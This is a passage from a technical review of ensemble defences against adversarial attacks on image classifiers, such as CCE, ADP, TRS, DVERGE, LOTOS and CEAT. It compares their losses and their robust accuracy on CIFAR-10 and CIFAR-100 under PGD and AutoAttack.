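They also stop the gradient at w, treating it as a fixed number when they compute the weight updates. This seems to matter because, if the gradient flowed through w, lowering w would often lower the loss. The promoting term would be −w ln w, which shrinks as w falls below 1/e (about 37%), so a member whose confidence in the true class was already below that level would be trained to lower it further. The demoting term, −(1 − w)H, would also push w down, at any level of confidence.

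With w fixed, promoting raises the logit of the true class in proportion to λ_pm·w(1 − w). This effect is strongest at w = 0.5 and weak when the member is nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. The soft indicator can also cancel the promotion of a member that is right. Suppose a member gives the true class probability 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. A hard switch would only promote it. With the soft indicator and both weights at 1, the gradient of the promoting term raises the true-class logit by 0.25, while the gradient of the demoting term lowers it by 0.27.

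When a member is badly wrong, the crossing terms mainly lower the rival's logit. For example, if member 2 in the first row of the table has its remaining 0.30 of probability spread evenly over the other eight classes, ordinary training on the true label would raise the true-class logit by 0.90 and lower the rival's by 0.60. The crossing terms together would lower the rival's logit by about the same amount, 0.61, but raise the true-class logit by only 0.16.

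### The two weights

Bui and colleagues set both λ_pm and λ_dm to 1 in their robustness mode. They describe λ_pm as controlling how much members agree on one another's adversarial examples, and λ_dm as controlling how much they disagree.

Demoting can conflict with ordinary adversarial training. If the attacks on two members end at nearly the same point, member 1 has to be right on x¹ and uncertain on x², although the two images hardly differ. In the extreme case where they coincide, a member with probability p for the true class receives a push on that class's logit of

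$$(1-p)\big[\,1+\lambda_{pm}\,p-\lambda_{dm}\,p\,(\ln p+H)\,\big].$$

If the remaining probability is spread evenly over nine other classes and λ_pm is 1, this stays positive at every p as long as λ_dm is below about 2.6. Without promoting, the limit is about 1.6. Above the limit, training makes the member less confident in the true class over some range of p. With a hundred classes, entropy can grow larger, and the limits fall to about 1.3 with promoting and 0.8 without. The same weights therefore mean stronger demoting on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

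The calculation is crude, but it fits one result. With promoting switched off, the two-member CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 29.8% under AutoAttack at a demoting weight (λ_dm) of 1 and 1.6% at a weight of 2. It is safer to raise λ_dm in small steps and run AutoAttack each time, since the ensemble with a weight of 2 still scored 23.9% under 100-step PGD. The detection mode, covered later, uses a weight of 5.

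### Results in robustness mode

Bui and colleagues compared CCE with adversarial training of a single network, joint adversarial training (which treats the whole ensemble as one network), and ADP combined with adversarial training. They used ensembles of small convolutional networks (CNNs), with four convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 only, they also tried ensembles of ResNet-20s, which are deeper and have shortcut connections between layers.

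All methods used ten steps of PGD in training. The budget for the small networks was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-20, the budget varied at random between 0.01 and 0.05, following Pang and colleagues' set-up for ADP. The test attacks had access to all the weights and the averaging rule. PGD ran for 100 steps on the small networks and 250 on ResNet-20, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

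The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| | Small CNN, CIFAR-10: PGD | AutoAttack | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10: PGD | AutoAttack | Small CNN, CIFAR-100: PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 38.0 | 25.1 | 41.4 | 16.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| Joint training, 2 members | 39.7 | 25.0 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 29.7 | 15.1 |
| ADP, 2 members | 42.2 | 24.4 | 44.2 | 17.3 | 30.9 | 14.8 |
| CCE, 2 members | 44.7 | 29.9 | 45.8 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 21.9 |
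| Joint training, 3 members | 40.8 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 18.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
| ADP, 3 members | 43.9 | 28.1 | 45.1 | 17.6 | 36.2 | 23.0 |
| CCE, 3 members | 46.8 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 20.8 | 39.5 | 25.9 |

For each number of members, CCE has the highest robust accuracy in every column. It also did best under the other attacks Bui and colleagues tried, including SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and the B&B attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

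On CIFAR-10, CCE reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The small-CNN ensembles all had about 76%, and CCE's ResNet ensembles reached 84.5% and 84.9%, about one point below the other ResNet ensembles. On CIFAR-100, CCE raised clean accuracy to 53.4% with two members, compared with 40.8% for one network and 41.4% for joint training. Some of its higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 probably comes from images that the baselines misclassified even before the attack.

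Comparison with the single-network row shows that joint training achieved little in these experiments. Under AutoAttack, two jointly trained small networks were no better than one on either dataset, and adding a third raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

For the three-member ResNet ensemble trained with CCE, accuracy is 48.6% under PGD and 20.8% under AutoAttack. Some gap is normal because AutoAttack combines four attacks and, as Croce and Hein point out, attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images, but the gap is usually much smaller. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 53.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 50.1% under AutoAttack for a much larger adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. They suspected gradient masking when the accuracy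 of another of their networks fell from 59.0% to 44.0%.

The single ResNet-20 also shows the gap (41.4% accuracy under PGD and 16.1% under AutoAttack), so promoting and demoting did not cause it. Something in the way Bui and colleagues trained these networks probably caused it. Their training attack on ResNet-20 took ten steps of ε/10 each, so it could move a pixel value by at most ε in total and could not cross the ball from one side to the other. The short steps may have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. The CIFAR-100 networks trained with the same ratio of step size to budget and lost 34% to 52% of their PGD accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57% to 61% for the ResNet-20 networks. The small CIFAR-10 networks, which trained with larger steps, lost 32% to 42%.

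For the small networks, most of the gap between accuracy under untargeted PGD and under AutoAttack disappears when PGD-style attacks target each wrong class in turn. The three-member CCE ensemble on CIFAR-10 had 46.8% accuracy under untargeted PGD, 34.1% under the strongest of these targeted attacks and 31.9% under AutoAttack. Untargeted PGD missed many adversarial examples that an attack with a different objective could find. Bui and colleagues did not report targeted attacks on ResNet-20, or which part of AutoAttack lowered its accuracy, so the cause of the gap on that network is unknown.

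PGD also gives the wrong order for the two architectures. Three ResNet-20 members trained with CCE are slightly more robust than three small CNNs under PGD, but 11 points less robust under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures are the ones to use for choosing between designs, and they are low in absolute terms. The single large network that Zhang and colleagues tested had higher robust accuracy than any of these ensembles, though it is far bigger than the ensembles' members.

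### What the crossing terms add

If both weights are zero, the crossing terms vanish and each member trains only on clean images and its own adversarial examples. This version of CCE, which Bui and colleagues call CCE-Base, is therefore the same as adversarially training the networks separately and averaging their outputs. They tested it with small CNNs but report no test with ResNet-20.

Under AutoAttack, CCE-Base already has nearly all of CCE's advantage over ADP.

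| | ADP | CCE-Base | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 members | 24.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 members | 28.1 | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 members | 14.8 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 members | 23.0 | 26.1 | 25.9 |

On CIFAR-10, separate training accounts for 4.8 of the 5.5 points with two members and 3.4 of the 3.8 points with three. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for all of the gain. These tests used 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The differences between CCE-Base and CCE are far too small to distinguish from chance. The two-member differences between ADP and CCE-Base are more convincing, especially the 7.2 points on CIFAR-100.

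Bui and colleagues interpret the ablation differently, crediting the transferring flow for what they call a "huge improvement" from the crossing terms. Their case is stronger under PGD, which they ran on all 10,000 test images, giving a standard error of about half a point. The next table gives CCE's accuracy minus CCE-Base's, in points. The targeted column uses the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, aimed at each class in turn. It was the strongest of their three targeted attacks on both ensembles.

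| | Untargeted PGD | Targeted at every class | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 members | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 members | +2.3 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 members | +1.7 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 members | +2.5 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

In every row, the gain shrinks as the attack gets stronger. This may be partly because the crossing terms make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. But the AutoAttack sample is too small to rule out a real gain of about a point, and the choice of test images does not easily explain the targeted results with three members. The crossing terms probably add between zero and two points. Running AutoAttack on the full test set, for several ensembles trained from different random weights, would narrow this range.

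Bui and colleagues also tested the two-member CIFAR-10 ensemble with and without each operation, giving each active operation a weight of 1. Under PGD, accuracy was 43.4% with neither operation, 42.7% with promoting alone, 43.3% with demoting alone and 44.7% with both. They conclude that the operations work only in combination. Under AutoAttack, the same four versions scored 29.2%, 29.7%, 29.8% and 29.9%, which is not evidence that the combination matters. Raising the promoting weight to 5, still without demoting, lowered PGD accuracy to 41.3%, while AutoAttack accuracy was 30.0%.

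### The change in the four subsets

Measuring the share of attacked images in each subset tests the transferring flow more directly. Bui and colleagues did this for two-member CIFAR-10 ensembles, attacking the averaged output with 20 steps of PGD.

| | CCE-Base | CCE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members right, S11 | 36.1% | 39.9% | +3.8 |
| Only member 1 right, S10 | 7.2% | 5.5% | −1.7 |
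| Only member 2 right, S01 | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 |
| Both wrong, S00 | 50.3% | 49.5% | −0.8 |
| Ensemble right | 43.3% | 45.5% | +2.2 |

Bui and colleagues take the larger S11 as evidence that images moved as they intended, and the direction of every change matches their design. But S00 shrank by only 0.8 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The other 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained by S11 correspond to images on which one member was already right. There is little evidence here that images moved out of S00, which is the change that would reduce the overlap between the members' insecure sets.

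Demoting should help the correct member decide the prediction when the other is wrong, and the shares can also be used to check this. Assuming the ensemble is wrong on all of S00, the averaged prediction was right on 7.2 of the 13.7 points where only one CCE-Base member was right. This is just over half, the same as for CCE, so demoting did not make the correct member decide the prediction more often under this attack.

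Members trained with the crossing terms also disagreed less than members trained without them, since S10 and S01 both shrank. This seems to conflict with the claim that CCE makes members more diverse, at least if diversity means being right on different attacked images. Bui and colleagues compare their method to bagging, where each member trains on a different sample of the data. The comparison fits CCE-Base better, because each member trains only on its own adversarial examples. In full CCE, every member trains on every adversarial example, and promoting trains them to give the same correct answer.

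### Separate and joint training

Bui and colleagues also attribute CCE-Base's advantage over ADP to diversity. They argue that the members diverge because different starting weights and PGD's random starting points give each one its own adversarial examples. But under the same attack, exactly one member was right on 13.7% of images for CCE-Base and 24.8% for ADP. CCE-Base's members failed together more often and were individually stronger, so individual strength better explains the advantage.

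The methods differ in where the adversarial examples come from and in which output the training loss uses. The table lists these choices with the results for small CNNs on CIFAR-10. Direct accuracy is the mean accuracy of the two members under 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Examples made against | Loss computed on | Members' direct accuracy | AutoAttack, 2 members | AutoAttack, 3 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
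| Joint | the average | the average | 32.2 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| ADP | the average | each member, plus a diversity term | 32.1 | 24.4 | 28.1 |
| CCE-Base | each member | each member | 40.4 | 29.2 | 31.5 |

ADP already trains each member on its own loss. Pang and colleagues note that because the members share no weights, summing their cross-entropies is equivalent to training them independently, and only the diversity term makes them interact. Yet ADP's members were as weak under direct attack as the jointly trained ones. This suggests that a member becomes robust by training on examples made against it, and that examples made against the members' average are too easy for some of them. This comparison cannot rule out that the diversity term also weakened ADP's members.

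Li and colleagues argue for training on examples made against the ensemble, because they think members that train only on their own adversarial examples leave the ensemble's weaknesses uncovered. Their method makes examples against the average but updates each member on its own loss. It reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Three methods that they describe as using each member's own examples reached between 44.3% and 47.7%, and three that use the ensemble's examples with one shared optimiser reached between 34.7% and 39.1%. These results show that training on the ensemble's examples need not produce a weak ensemble. They don't isolate the effect of the source of the examples, because Li and colleagues' method also weights images by how far the other members disagree on them, and the three weakest methods used a different optimiser from the rest.

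Bui and colleagues' results conflict most directly with those of Grefenstette and colleagues, whose jointly trained pair was five points more accurate under PGD than their separately trained one. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, the separately trained pair was more accurate, at 43.4% compared with 39.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues used much larger members, which may be better able to learn a joint solution, and averaged their main results over three training runs. They published before AutoAttack existed, so it is unknown whether joint training would keep its advantage under that attack. In Bui and colleagues' small networks, the benefit of joint training over one network was 1.7 points under PGD and disappeared under AutoAttack.

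Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit from joint training. Five jointly trained ResNet-18 members had 51.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.0% for a single network. Five members trained one after another reached 54.4%, but they used a modified loss, which by itself raised a single network to 51.9%. The better approach probably depends on member size and training details. It is worth training the members separately at least once, since a more elaborate method has to beat that simplest baseline.

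### Training time

Bui and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set (an epoch) with ResNet-20 members on a single graphics card.

| | 2 members | 3 members |
|---|---|---|
| Joint adversarial training | 205 s | 319 s |
| ADP | 210 s | 328 s |
| CCE | 356 s | 546 s |

One adversarially trained network took 109 seconds per epoch, so training two separately should take about 218. Over the full 180 epochs, that comes to about 11 hours, compared with 18 for CCE. Separate members can also train in parallel on different machines, whereas CCE members have to exchange adversarial examples at every step.

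The extra time is surprisingly long, given that most of the work in each step is the ten-step attack, which CCE-Base also needs. With two members, passing the examples across adds only two training passes to about 24 passes in all. A more efficient implementation might therefore add much less than the 63% that these times imply.

At the measured speed, training two members with CCE takes 356 seconds per epoch, while training three members separately would take 327 seconds. If the ratio is similar for small CNNs, training a third member is a better use of the time than CCE. Under AutoAttack, three separately trained small CNNs had 31.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, while two trained with CCE had 29.9% and 21.9%. A third member increases the compute needed for each prediction by about half, so the crossing terms are most worth trying when prediction compute limits the ensemble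 to two members.

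## Other training methods that make members fail differently

In CCE, members learn from one another's adversarial examples. Most other methods instead add a penalty to the training loss that grows when members have something in common. This may be the wrong classes they favour, the gradients of their losses, the features they rely on or the directions that their layers amplify. The loss usually has the form

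$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i}C\big(f^i(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\text{similarity}(f^i,f^j).$$

The first part keeps each member accurate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most of these methods work with or without adversarial training, and that choice matters more than the penalty.

### Outputs: ADP

ADP spreads the members' leftover probability over different wrong classes. For one training image, take each member's output, remove the probability of the true class and scale the rest to length 1. Pang and colleagues place these vectors side by side in a matrix M and measure diversity as

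$$D=\det(M^\top M),$$

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. With two members, D is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if both members divide their leftover probability in the same proportions, and 1 if the vectors are orthogonal. Probabilities cannot be negative, so orthogonal vectors have no class in common. With ten classes, three members could each keep three of the nine wrong classes to themselves. With two classes there is only one wrong class, and the members have no way to differ.

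The full loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ADP}}=\sum_i C\big(f^i(x),y\big)-\alpha\,H\big(f^{en}(x)\big)-\beta\ln D .$$

The entropy term H rewards the ensemble for being less certain, which keeps some probability on the wrong classes. The diversity term D depends only on the proportions among the wrong classes, so members can score well on it while giving those classes almost no probability. Pang and colleagues prove that without H, the loss is lowest when every member gives the true class 100%, however large β is, which leaves no probability to distribute among the wrong classes.

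ADP is meant for attacks that fool several members at once. If the members choose different wrong classes, the average may still favour the true class. With two equally confident members, this happens only if each gives its wrong class less than two thirds of the probability, and a strong attack can push them above that. The penalty also applies only to the images used in training. If those are clean images, it has little influence on the members' outputs elsewhere in the ball.

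ADP does not itself generate adversarial examples, so it takes little compute. Calculating the determinant takes time proportional to the cube of the number of members, which is negligible for small ensembles. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained three ResNet-20 members with ADP in 2.0 hours, compared with 1.0 hour for ordinary training. After training, 60% to 70% of adversarial examples still transferred between members. At a budget of 0.02, their eight-member ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under attacks that used its own weights and 0.4% under attacks that did not. This suggests gradient masking, which matters for the later attacks on ADP.

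### Gradients: GAL and TRS

Kariyappa and Qureshi want to lower the largest cosine between any two members' loss gradients. A maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so they use a smooth substitute, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

$$\text{GAL}=\ln\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x\ell_i,\nabla_x\ell_j)\big).$$

They add λ times this to the members' average cross-entropy. For two members, GAL is the cosine, and its lowest value is −1. In larger ensembles, the cosines cannot all be −1. The squared length of a sum of N unit vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine between pairs is at least −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five.

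The substitute is also quite loose. If two of three members have identical gradients and the third has the opposite gradient, GAL is 1.24, only slightly worse than the 1.10 for three orthogonal gradients. Yet the first two members are as vulnerable as possible to each other's adversarial examples. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between two members of their three-member GAL ensemble.

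GAL needs no adversarial examples, but it does require a change of architecture. Ordinary ReLU units make many entries of the gradient exactly zero, so the penalty gives the network too little to learn from. Kariyappa and Qureshi replace the ReLU units with leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope for negative inputs. Because the penalty contains a gradient, each weight update requires differentiating a second time. Training took Yang and colleagues 7.5 hours.

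Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL to defend against attackers who lack the weights, and combined it with the frozen-network training of Tramèr and colleagues. They tested an ensemble of five ResNet-20 members with momentum attacks made on another ensemble at a budget of 0.03. Accuracy was 10.2% with ordinary training, 50.0% with GAL, 66.5% with frozen networks and 74.1% with both. Frozen networks alone helped more than GAL alone and reduced clean accuracy less, from 88.9% with ordinary training to 87.9%, compared with 84.0% for GAL.

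*TRS* changes this approach by penalising the absolute value of the cosine, so the best outcome is orthogonal gradients. The reason given is that members with opposite gradients would contradict each other on the same image. In the linear example, however, opposite gradients removed the joint attack completely, while orthogonal ones left it with at least half its strength. TRS therefore gives up some possible protection to keep the members consistent.

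The second change is a penalty on long gradients anywhere near the image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRS}}=\lambda_a\big|\cos(\nabla_x\ell_F,\nabla_x\ell_G)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|_2\big).$$

A PGD-like search finds the point x̂ in the ball where the two gradients are longest, and training shortens the gradients at that point. These points are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the search increases the gradient length rather than the loss, and the cross-entropy is computed only on clean images. The search takes a lot of compute because every step has to differentiate a gradient.

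The search also accounts for most of the benefit. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, that *TRS* reports on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD.

| Training | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Low cosine only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Low cosine, short gradients at the image itself | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| Low cosine, short gradients throughout the ball (TRS) | 50.5 | 15.1 |

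Smaller gradients limit how far an attacker can raise a member's loss, regardless of the other members. Much of the strength of TRS may therefore come from making each member harder to fool. Even so, its accuracy was only 15.1% at about two thirds of the usual perturbation budget.

### Features: DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN

DVERGE builds on the idea that networks share fragile features. It runs as follows:

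1. Train all members on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. Take a training image x, say of a cat, and an unrelated image x_s, say of a ship.
3. For each member j, change the ship within a budget until one of the member's hidden layers responds to it almost as it does to the cat. The result, x′_j, still looks like a ship.
4. Train every other member on x′_j with the label "ship".
5. Repeat with new images, choosing the hidden layer at random in each pass through the data.

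Member i thus minimises

$$\mathcal L^i=\sum_{j\neq i}C\big(f^i(x'_j),y_s\big).$$

The member being trained learns to ignore the patterns that make member j classify the image as a cat. Unlike in adversarial training, it never trains on examples made against itself, so it can keep using fragile features as long as the other members do not use them. Yang and colleagues first considered directly rewarding a member for not classifying x′_j as a cat, but that reward has no limit and training could diverge. They also dropped a separate term for clean images, because x′_j is already close to the clean ship image.

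The tests used three-member ResNet-20 ensembles and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The outside attack used 30 adversarial versions of each image, made on ordinary ensembles, and an image counted as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly. The ensemble attack ran 50 steps of PGD on the averaged output. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Clean | Outside attack, 0.03 | Ensemble attack, 0.01 | Ensemble attack, 0.03 | Training hours |
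|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 | 11.5 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 44.1 | not given |

DVERGE nearly stopped transfer between its members. At a budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. Yet an attack on the members' averaged output at the same budget cut accuracy to 2.2%. The joint step in the linear example had the same effect, and the DVERGE result shows that it also occurs in trained networks, for almost every image.

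When Yang and colleagues raised the budget in step 3 from 0.03 to 0.07, accuracy under the outside attack rose from 4.2% to 53.2%, but transfer between the three members fell only from 8–10% to 3–6%. That drop in transfer is hardly large enough to explain the gain in accuracy. Training against larger changes probably also made each member less sensitive.

The other experiment varied the hidden layer used in step 3. Members had fewer adversarial examples in common with deep layers, but the ensemble was more robust with early ones. At a budget of 0.01, the ensemble attack left 39.3% accuracy with an early layer and 31.0% with a deep one. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to early layers producing members that were harder to fool directly.

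Some members of larger DVERGE ensembles can also remain vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. In a five-member ensemble trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples made against the second member fooled the fourth. Raising the training budget from 0.05 to 0.07 increased accuracy under outside attack from 57.2% to 66.5%, but reduced accuracy under ensemble attack at 0.01 from 48.9% to 42.3%. Tuning the budget on outside attacks alone would therefore have selected the ensemble that was weaker against an attacker with the weights.

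An outside attacker can also do better by training a DVERGE ensemble and making adversarial examples on it. Accuracy for three members was then 23.8% instead of 51.0%.

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points, depending on the number of members. Accuracy under the outside attack rose slightly, but accuracy under ensemble attack at 0.03 fell from 48.2% to 44.1% with three members and from 48.9% to 40.8% with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to limited capacity, since a small network that learns more fragile features has less room for robust ones. The DVERGE loss also adds a term for every other member, so it outweighs adversarial training more as the ensemble grows. A builder who adds members should reduce the weight of the DVERGE loss accordingly.

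LAFED and FASTEN are later methods in the same family. According to Li and colleagues, LAFED uses information about the other members' vulnerabilities to make the members' internal representations less alike. FASTEN reuses knowledge from earlier stages of training and separates the features of different classes. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) say that FASTEN saves time by using faster but weaker attacks during training.

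### Layer operators: LOTOS

LOTOS acts directly on the layers. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. The direction the matrix stretches most is its first singular vector, and the stretch factor in that direction is its spectral norm. Limiting every layer's spectral norm also limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

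Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited the spectral norms of three ResNet-18 members to various values. The lower the limit, the more robust each member was under direct attack, but the higher the conditional transfer rate between members. They explain this with an inequality. If x′ is an adversarial example made against F, and both losses have Lipschitz constant L, the networks' average losses R satisfy

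$$|R_F(x')-R_G(x')|\le 2L\epsilon+|R_F(x)-R_G(x)| .$$

With a small L, the two losses stay close under attack. But they would also be close if the attack fooled neither network, so the inequality doesn't predict more transfer. The evidence for more transfer comes from the experiments.

The conditional rate can rise even when members fail together less often. Suppose that limiting the norms lowers an attack's success on its source from 90% to 60% and raises the conditional rate from 60% to 80%. The attack then fools both members on 48% of images instead of 54%. The conditional rate may rise because the images that still fool a robust member are hard for every network.

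LOTOS tries to keep the individual robustness without the extra transfer. Let A and B be the matrices of the same layer in two members, with singular vectors v and v′. The penalty for this layer is

$$S_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\Big[\max\big(0,\|Av'_i\|_2-m\big)+\max\big(0,\|Bv_i\|_2-m\big)\Big].$$

The penalty applies when a direction that one member's layer stretches strongly comes out of the other member's layer longer than m. The full loss adds this penalty, averaged over layers and pairs of members, to the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. A small m reduces transfer the most but makes individual members somewhat less robust. A larger m, such as 0.8, preserves more of their robustness but reduces transfer less.

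The method is cheap because it usually needs only the first direction (k = 1). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove for simplified convolutional layers, with one channel and circular padding, that

$$\|Av'_p\|_2\le\sqrt{e^2+\pi\|f\|_2^2\,T^2\,p/n}\quad\text{if}\quad\|Av'_1\|_2\le e,$$

where f is the filter, T its length and n the size of the input. For a 3 × 3 filter (T = 9) of length ‖f‖ = 1 on a 32 × 32 image, the right side exceeds 1 from the fifth direction on. That is no limit at all for a layer whose spectral norm is already 1. Their measurements are better support for the choice, since raising k to 15 lowered transfer by less than one percentage point. Applying the penalty only to the first layer also worked, which allows members with different architectures.

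The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks generated on separately trained networks. The members are ResNet-18 networks. Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values.

| Ensemble | No limit on norms | Norms limited to 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| 3 members, no batch normalisation | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| 9 members, no batch normalisation | 17.0 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
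| 3 members, with TRS | 30.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| 3 members, with adversarial training | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |

Without batch normalisation, one network with limited norms had 26.2% accuracy, and combining three or nine of them added almost nothing. Ordinary networks gained just as little, going from 16.1% for one network to 17.0% for nine. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take the first result as a sign that robust members need not make a robust ensemble. However, the higher transfer rate between the limited networks did not visibly make combining them less useful than combining ordinary ones.

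The gain from nine LOTOS members is much more striking, which is consistent with the geometry of orthogonal linear models. If N linear models have orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, an ℓ2 attack split equally among them does only 1/√N as much damage to each model as an attack of the same size aimed at that model alone. That is 58% for three models and 33% for nine. This reduction isn't guaranteed for ℓ∞ attacks, because if the models depend on different pixels, a single perturbation can damage every model as much as a direct attack would.

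With adversarial training, the 1.6-point gain over ordinary members may be due to chance, because the standard deviations are about one point. Batch normalisation is another weakness, because it can undo the limit on the layer before it. The most important gap is that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked the members with access to their weights, but attacked the ensembles only without it. DVERGE also did well on both of those tests, but failed almost completely when the attacker used the averaged output.

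### Sharing out the hard examples: iGAT and CEAT

Some methods give members different training examples instead of penalising similarity. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) derives one such method, iGAT, from a theory of why an ensemble can make fewer errors than a single network on difficult examples. iGAT takes adversarial examples that are hard for the whole ensemble and uses a probabilistic rule to distribute them among the members. An extra loss term corrects the members' worst weaknesses. iGAT has to be added to another ensemble defence. It improved the results of existing defences by up to 17%, but this maximum is weak evidence of the usual gain.

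Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT), from Li and colleagues (2025), gives more weight to examples on which the other members disagree. Suppose that members a, b and c are in training and it is a's turn. The adversarial examples, made against the ensemble's average, fall into four groups:

| | c right | c wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **b right** | a can hardly change the result | a probably decides the result |
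| **b wrong** | a probably decides the result | a can hardly change the result |

Li and colleagues argue that the examples on which b and c disagree lie near the ensemble's decision boundary, so member a should concentrate on them. This argument is exact if the ensemble takes a majority vote. If it averages its members' outputs instead, a confident member a can sometimes override b and c even when they agree.

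They first tried a hard switch, which applied an extra penalty or left it out depending on the group. Training was slow, because the penalty appeared or vanished as soon as one member changed its prediction. Their account is also inconsistent, because they conclude that the penalty helps on examples where b and c disagree, but describe the successful version as applying it to examples where they agree.

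The final method replaces the switch with a continuous weight. Let h_b and h_c be the probabilities that b and c give to the true class. The weight on an adversarial example x̃ is

$$e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|},$$

which is 1 when the two members agree and grows as they move apart. The loss for member a is

$$\mathcal L_a=C\big(f_a(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\big|f_a(x)-y\big|^2+\mu e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\big|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\big|^2 .$$

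The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second pulls the output on the clean image x towards the true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The third keeps the outputs on the clean and attacked images close.

Both λ and μ appear twice, once in front of the exponential and once inside it. Raising μ therefore increases the penalty on every example, including those on which b and c agree:

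| Difference between h_b and h_c | Total weight, μ = 1 | Total weight, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 742 |

At μ = 5, a few examples on which the others disagree sharply can dominate a batch. Examples that fool both b and c get the lowest weight, even though they defeat the ensemble most reliably. The loss also doesn't push members to differ from each other, since it trains each one to give stable outputs where the others disagree. CEAT had the lowest attack success rates between members in Li and colleagues' comparison, but stronger members would lower those rates even if their errors were equally similar.

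Li and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with three ResNet-20 members. They ran all the methods themselves, including those of other groups. PGD used 20 steps at a budget of 0.031.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19 | 45.98 | 36.05 |
| GAL | 79.64 | 42.56 | 34.70 |
| TRS | 80.38 | 45.74 | 39.06 |
| DVERGE | 85.38 | 48.72 | 44.27 |
| LAFED | 86.94 | 49.24 | 46.04 |
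| FASTEN | 81.21 | 51.44 | 47.71 |
| CEAT, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14 | 52.07 | 46.74 |
| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74 | 59.25 | 51.75 |

With the larger μ, CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 4 points higher than the best rival's. With the larger λ, CEAT has the highest clean accuracy but is slightly less robust than FASTEN. Li and colleagues report that only FASTEN took less time to train.

Their ablation changes how the lead should be interpreted. It starts from a baseline in which each member simply trains on the ensemble's adversarial examples with its own loss and optimiser.

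| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.51 | 56.36 |
| With the stability term, unweighted | 83.11 | 59.74 |
| With the stability term, weighted by disagreement | 83.98 | 60.48 |
| With the stability and clean-image terms, unweighted | 85.32 | 58.43 |
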